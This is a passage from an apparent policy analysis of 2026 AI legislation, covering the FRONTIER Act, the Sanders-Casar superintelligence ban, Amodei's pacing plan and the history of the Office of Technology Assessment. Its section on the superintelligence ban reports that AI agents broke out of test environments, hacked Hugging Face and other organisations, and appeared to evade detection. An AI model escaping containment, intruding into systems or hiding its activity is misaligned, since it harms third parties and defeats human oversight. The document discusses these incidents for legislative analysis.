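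By that standard, a reporting duty does fairly well, because it produces information about whether it is useful and a legislature can repeal it. A ten-year moratorium does badly, because it commits the states to one guess about the risk for far longer than anyone can forecast AI. A ban on release is harder to judge. Governments can lift it, but by then a company may have lost its position or patients may have gone without a useful drug. Allowing release can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

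### How much evidence to require

Two papers from 2025 disagree, though less than their titles suggest, about what lawmakers should do while the evidence is incomplete. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns against requiring strong evidence of harm before any regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure. An unprecedented danger will therefore look unproven until it occurs. The paper compares the demand for more proof with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by disputing the science.

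Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI laws to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such laws, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including Britain and the United States, could do considerably more.

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published in *Science*, puts more weight on gathering evidence before choosing a remedy. Its contributors include Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed California's SB 1047. They want scientific understanding to guide policy and see defining credible evidence as an early task. But they also want governments to speed up the supply of evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring more disclosure from large developers, monitoring harms afterwards and protecting independent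 researchers from legal threats.

Both papers thus support something like California's SB 53. They disagree about costly duties that apply before anyone has shown a harm. Bommasani and colleagues' approach would delay such duties until the evidence justified them, at the risk of acting late. Casper and colleagues' account of biased evidence is a good reason not to treat a lack of proven harm as proof of safety, but it does not show how large a precaution a legislator should impose.

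The proposed moratorium conflicts with both. It would have stopped states from enforcing the disclosure and reporting rules that could have provided the information to settle whether stronger rules were necessary, and Congress had no replacement ready.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a middle course in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, before he joined Anthropic. A developer or government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguards must prevent both misuse by customers and theft of the model.

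The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on the rule. Someone who thinks it is decades away should expect almost no burden until then, while someone who expects it next year gets safeguards that are ready on time. The scheme also fits Collingridge's advice, because planning goes ahead while the burdensome step waits for a test result.

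Company frameworks such as Anthropic's are if-then commitments, which are hard to apply when test results are unclear. This happened with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Another company might have read the same results as permission to go ahead. An if-then law would therefore also have to specify what follows from an unclear result.

The two sides would accept different evidence for the "if". The White House's March proposal focuses on demonstrable harms, which suggests that the administration would want a record of injuries or losses that existing law had failed to prevent. In practice, a demonstrated ability was enough to change officials' minds before any disaster. In May 2026, after previews of Mythos had shown what the model could do to software, they considered requiring government clearance for some frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, the president's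 chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs.

More cautious researchers would also ask about marginal risk, the extra harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or an older tool. Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this standard for open models in 2024. The planning trial for Claude Opus 4 measured something close to marginal risk because it included an unaided comparison group.

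Those who want to act sooner would accept a gap in safeguards as a reason to legislate, even without a harm or a failed test. The AI Security Institute described such a gap in its November 2026 letter to Burnham. It reported "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems and concluded, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them. A developer could answer the letter by showing that its techniques work on more capable models, but it currently has no legal duty in Britain to try.

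## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

US federal law imposes no such duty either. The main bipartisan attempt to create one is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, subject the largest developers to outside assessment, and let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency. It would also displace much of what the three state frontier laws require.

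The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that, even without such a statute, the Trump administration was already regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria".

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider the draft. The sponsors therefore split it up and put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate bill.

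### Three tiers of developer

All three tiers start from the same test as the state laws. In the text that the US House sponsors released, a frontier model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. The two higher tiers also depend on the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, and a developer's tier can change on the first day of any month.

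| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Respond in writing to each assessment | Ongoing assessment of whether the precautions are adequate |

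The lowest tier's duties resemble California's basic ones. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or 24 hours to tell the police if people's lives were in imminent danger. Incidents include theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such an escape would probably count as loss of control, but the bill does not define the phrase.

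The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California lets each company decide most of the framework's content, whereas the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements. To develop, release or run a frontier model, a large developer would also have to file a yearly statement naming its main owners and pay a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a statement.

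Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation.

### A start-up with investors but few customers

The start-up in the section on state laws had raised $3 billion from investors but had only $120 million in revenue, so the three states imposed only the basic duties on it for its frontier model.

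Suppose it also spent $1.4 billion on AI in the 36 months before it released the model in February 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer because it passes the $50 million revenue threshold and the $1 billion spending threshold. It would need a safety framework, an auditor and a registration. Its revenue and spending would both be far below the thresholds for the top tier.

If the same start-up had no sales at all, it would drop to the lowest tier regardless of its spending. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. He wants either revenue or spending to be enough for the top tier. But under that rule, a carmaker with billions in sales would become a very large frontier developer if it trained even one model above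 10^26 operations. A threshold based on spending alone would avoid both problems.

### Independent verification

Under the bill, an outside auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) must also judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. An IVO needs a licence from the Commerce Department and must be independent of the AI industry. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them.

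The developer chooses its IVO and must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether those corrections are enough.

The IVO assesses whether the company meets "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the IVO accepted the developer's forecast of $20 billion in benefits, the risk would be acceptable by a simple calculation. But the developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while other people could bear most of the loss.

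Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. The bill's text largely supports this objection. An IVO can recommend corrections, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting them. The Under Secretary's rules could still make some corrections mandatory, and an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

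It is also unclear how strict the IVOs would be. King expects competition to reward good ones, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. But a developer might equally prefer a lenient one. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Injured people could rarely sue an IVO, because the bill protects it from liability for catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

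### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model, whatever the size of its developer, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two steps:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and let it fix the problem, but can skip the warning if there is no time.
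- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only by making new findings each time.

Each order must state what would end it. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

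These rules would have made the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models easier to contest, because officials would have had to state what would end the controls. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign buyers, could still argue that this limit did not apply.

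The procedures would also protect developers less at first, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days.

An order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This is one of the few places in American legislation where distillation matters. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop an unrelated company that had trained its own model on those outputs.

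### Preemption

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the preemption clause targets. States could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risks. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A state attorney general could also sign up to receive developers' reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

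This is much narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision, according to King. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. After seven weeks of revisions, in a press release published by Capitol Releases, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

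However, the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, while the new version's has no end date. It would also apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would not owe a federal safety framework for another year. The very large ones would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO, and the licensing rules alone could take six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the verification market to take years to develop. In the meantime, states could not enforce the duties that the federal ones were meant to replace. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

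The group also worries that courts could apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The part on incident reporting somewhat supports that reading, because it refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. A state law that made developers report a medical chatbot's dangerous errors could therefore be at risk.

The draft had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent protection for employees, though it lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. California's rule against retaliation would probably survive, since it is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports as such.

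### Who may change the thresholds

The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to publish a decision on whether an increase was justified. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This restriction conflicts with the instructions in the same section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would be required to cover it but would lack the power to do so.

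The restriction looks deliberate, since the sponsors also mention only increases in their summary. Its one advantage is that a small developer can be sure no official will extend the law to its existing models. King would let the threshold move in either direction and would also cover models that score high enough on tests the Commerce Department chooses. An official list of tests would avoid the uncertainty that led California to drop a similar clause from SB 1047, but it would not help with duties that start before training.

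The bill's cross-references need correcting too. In the text the sponsors released, dated the day before they introduced the bill, the definitions are numbered (1) to (22), but other clauses refer to them by letter. For example, the clause granting the power to raise the compute threshold and the definition of a frontier developer both cite "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist.

The intended meaning is easy to work out, since L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and the twelfth definition is "frontier model". A court would probably read the text that way, and Congress could correct it with a technical amendment. Until then, a developer disputing its status would have an extra argument.

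### From revenue to spending

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), separated its tiers by revenue alone. A company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have been a frontier developer if its revenue in the previous calendar year was over $50 million, and a large frontier developer if that revenue was over $500 million. The $500 million threshold would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. A developer with no revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

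The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue requirement from the lowest tier and added a spending requirement to the higher ones. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said that tying coverage to large investments in AI research would spare smaller innovators. That is true of a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $400 million in AI spending over three years, which would have been a large developer under the June draft but not under the new bill. But the change also moves a start-up with $120 million in revenue and $1.4 billion in spending into a higher tier, while the draft would have left it in the lower one.

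Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose because it shows how much effort a company puts into AI. Revenue shows how well the company sells its products, which may have little to do with AI.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should choose which companies to regulate rather than which models. The law would cover a company if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeded a set amount. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly. Ball joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.

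They argue in part that reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability, and that training compute will become harder to define. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, so someone must decide whether to count the repeated work. A model might one day keep learning while customers use it, so running it would also be training it. Or a covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. If states answered such questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not another. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time checking.

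Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think dangerous abilities can replace compute as the threshold yet, because researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Early regulation is partly meant to help answer those questions, and a company-based rule can begin before they are answered. It can also address risks that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

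The FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by company size, but it covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply only to models above that threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. Even if OpenAI had trained a larger model that brought it under the bill, it would not have had to publish a transparency report on o1-mini.

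A purely company-based rule would miss small developers with dangerous models, since a company could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the new risks of the most advanced systems, which they say only five to ten American companies produce. Their approach is therefore best suited to discovering a danger when it first appears.

Spending can also be hard to measure. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether a company records it as an expense or an investment. But a company may use the same data centre to train models and to run them for customers, and the bill gives no method for dividing the cost.

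The bill includes affiliates' spending to stop companies from staying below a threshold by splitting their spending among related firms. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly.

### Other proposals

S. 2938, which would make release depend on a federal evaluation programme, is much stricter. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers would have to hand over details of a system's training and design on request. The bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki, whereas $1 million is the maximum for most violations of the FRONTIER Act.

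The definition of a covered system in S. 2938 can change only with Congress's approval. Congress has good reason to keep that control in a bill that can keep products off the market, since an agency could otherwise extend the ban to many more companies on its own. But requiring approval also slows changes. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold, officials would have to wait for Congress, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. They would also need Congress to remove harmless models from the law's coverage, which the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary do alone.

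Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The law would regulate Anthropic, which has direct experience of the problem from the June export controls. But Anthropic would also benefit from rules that resemble its existing practices, because its competitors would have to change more. Congress should therefore check whether each proposed duty reduces risk or mainly raises rivals' costs.

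In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have their own draft. House Democrat Josh Gottheimer has called for government review.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the June package could be combined for a December vote. Also in September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

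The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. By 1 December, according to a *Politico* report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

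The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would then have to reintroduce them.

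## The proposed superintelligence ban and plans to slow development

Some lawmakers think that even the FRONTIER Act would intervene too late, because a dangerous enough system might be impossible to control once it exists. Their argument gained support after July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

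### The Hugging Face intrusion

Models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out of it, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services. The models' behaviour looked in some ways designed to evade detection, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

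Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and got into the real systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. These incidents all happened during testing, before a law that applies only on release would have covered the models.

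Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Being able to shut down a model limits damage only if someone notices the problem in time, which is harder when agents hide what they are doing.

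In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the AI bills already before Congress, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further by proposing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders argued that if the AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

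### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It contains:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity
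- a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence
- an immediate pause in work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to file a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities.

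People who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause uses the same threshold as the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but with far heavier consequences. An American developer that reached the threshold would have to stop work, although a training run of that size would cost only about $10 million at the prices Jack Clark used in 2024.

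The pause also has no fixed end date. A president who was slow to staff the department would prolong it, intentionally or not. Meanwhile, developers could keep improving models below the threshold. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a model trained two years from now with just under 10^25 operations could match one that would take nearly 8 × 10^25 today.

### Whether current models already qualify

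The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they published it, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If Brockman was right, a ban using the first definition would probably have covered a product that OpenAI had just put on sale.

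Under the introduced version, Astra would have to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Whether it does depends largely on which humans it is compared with. Astra may well beat the average adult at most written work, since few adults can program, translate and solve university mathematics problems. Showing that it beats the best specialist in most fields would be much harder. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, avoids this uncertainty by requiring a system to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No current model meets that test, but a law that applied only once a model did might come too late to be useful.

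The precursor clause reaches further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill lists six traits, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Deployment inside a company counts too. Five of the traits can be compared with what recent models have done:

| Precursor trait | Evidence from recent models | Does it qualify? |
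|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research, by METR's estimate | Probably |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests | Yes |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | People using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high when planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Possibly, if help with planning counts |
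| Deceiving people | OpenAI's agents appeared to avoid detection | Probably |
| Modifying its own functions | Some agents can rewrite their own instructions or tools | Depends on what "functions" means |

Reason's objection is therefore sound, at least as a reading of the text. The sponsors' own press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

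The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Developers cannot be sure what a large model can do until they have trained it, so a prosecutor could argue that starting the training run was itself reckless.

When Casar introduced the bill, two months before Reason's article, he said "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Its text, however, doesn't exempt models already on the market from the ban on precursor traits. A better defence is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. But hacking ability is hard to separate from useful skills, as Project Glasswing showed.

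The sponsors could fix much of this by defining each trait as a score on a named test and giving existing models time to comply. As the bill stands, almost every leading developer would have to rely on prosecutors not to enforce it literally.

Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) agrees with part of the bill. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even for several years, but opposes a permanent ban that binds only the United States. The bill would direct the government to seek international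 agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without waiting for them.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants the leading companies to move more slowly. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

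The wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Each round could be faster than the last, leaving people less time to find out what a new model can do before it helps produce its successor. A fixed wait guarantees them at least some time to do this.

A statute would have to specify when the wait begins. The end of training is easy to record, but developers can use a saved copy of a model before training ends, and many keep training a model after release. Starting the wait when staff first use the model for research would fit its purpose better, and an evaluator inside the company could check the date in the company's logs. Starting it only after outside testing would protect the public most, but a slow tester could delay a developer for months.

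The law would also need a measure of "much stronger". Training compute alone would not be an adequate measure, as GPT-5 showed. One option is a fourfold increase in effective compute, which triggers full testing under Anthropic's 2025 policy. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Together, these rates increase effective compute 14-fold a year, or fourfold in a little over six months. If a developer released a new model at each fourfold increase, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up roughly a third to a half of the time between models.

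Legislators could instead use the length of software tasks that models can complete, which METR found to be doubling about every 110 days. If each doubling started a new wait, the newest model would be unavailable for AI research 55% of the time with a 60-day wait and 82% of the time with a 90-day wait. The choice of measure could therefore matter more than the choice between 60 and 90 days. Both calculations assume that the wait doesn't slow progress, though Amodei hopes it will.

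Developers could avoid either trigger by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. To prevent this, the law would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. It would also have to define "help", because a model can write training code, generate training data or score another model's answers, and a ban on only one of these would still allow the others.

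*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, had asked for work on some of these problems. It urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools matter because a company or country that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals are doing the same. The signatories had less to gain from new rules than their employers did, and many had probably seen how much of the research AI was already doing.

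### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping their industry's rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks had also supported the failed moratorium on state AI laws, so he was unlikely to favour a federal law this demanding.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Anthropic can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, which would burden a small competitor more. The power to block training could also favour established companies if officials trusted their safety teams more. Congress could reduce both problems by exempting developers below a high spending threshold.

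The effect of the wait depends on what the law compares a new model with. If it is compared with the developer's own previous model, a start-up that is catching up would make large jumps and have to wait after each one, even though other companies' better models were already in use. Anthropic would benefit from that. If it is compared with the best model from any developer, only a company that surpassed that model would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. This version would hurt Anthropic most when it was in the lead. Legislators can therefore keep the wait and remove much of Anthropic's advantage by choosing the second comparison, but companies would then have to show regulators what their unreleased models can do.

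### Defining a system nobody has built

Legislatures have banned things that did not exist, although Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues against a superintelligence ban on the grounds that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. Parliament could define that offence by a physical act, placing a certain kind of embryo in a woman's body. Nobody knows which method would produce superintelligence, so Sanders and Casar instead have to define it by what it could do or by warning signs.

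Amodei's wait avoids this difficulty because officials would only need to agree on whether a new model is much stronger than an existing one, not on what superintelligence is. But the wait alone would never require a developer to stop, so a company could complete every wait and still end up with a system that nobody can control. His plan relies on the government to stop developers by blocking risky training, and officials would then need a standard for "risky", which brings back much of the problem of definition.

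Congress could also attach lighter consequences to an uncertain definition, so that a poor one does less damage than it would in a criminal law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, also defines superintelligence, as Congress Docket shows, but uses the term partly for planning. Its federal programme would prepare options, including possible nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, according to Congress.wiki.

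Some supporters of a ban think there is little time left for planning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House, said in November that a pause and a ban "can't wait until 2027".

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. This would bring him closer to Amodei, since both would regulate something AI companies already do rather than a future machine. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A workable ban would have to set a limit on how much AI research AI systems may do, and the government currently has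 no routine way to find out how much they already do. The disclosures and audits that Lori Trahan wants to add to the FRONTIER Act would begin to provide that information.

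## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

Other members of Congress besides Greg Casar have had trouble explaining how a technical rule would work. "We need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress", said Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Congress had an agency for this purpose from 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

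### How OTA worked

In the 1960s Congress voted on large scientific programmes without technical advisers of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, complained in 1963 that committees often relied on advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), also quotes Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, who said in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in federal agencies.

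The chair of a congressional committee could request a study, either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also start one, and so could its director, after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress could not request one individually. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. It set OTA's policies and chose the director.

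For its last decade OTA could employ at most 143 people, so it hired specialist contractors and convened panels of outside experts. Its reports set out several options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that this approach suited legislators better than reports from the National Academies, whose panels of scientists usually try to agree on what Congress should do. He wrote that many members would rather see the pros and cons and decide for themselves.

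OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million a year by the time it closed.

### A report on air pollution

During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA's staff wrote a report on air pollution and helped two committees with modelling, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. The committees used this work to understand what different provisions of the law would do.

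Legislators choosing an AI threshold need similar help. The nearest equivalent is a forecast by Kumar and Manning, researchers outside Congress, of how many models each compute threshold would cover. House Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that OTA helped, is now responsible for the FRONTIER Act.

OTA's studies could also save money. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had served on its board, credited a study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers with saving $368 million, about 17 times OTA's final annual budget. He also said that OTA's research on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal energy venture, had helped save $60 billion. That figure is a weaker measure of OTA's value, because oil prices fell in the 1980s and Congress had other reasons to give up on synthetic fuel.

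### Why Congress closed it

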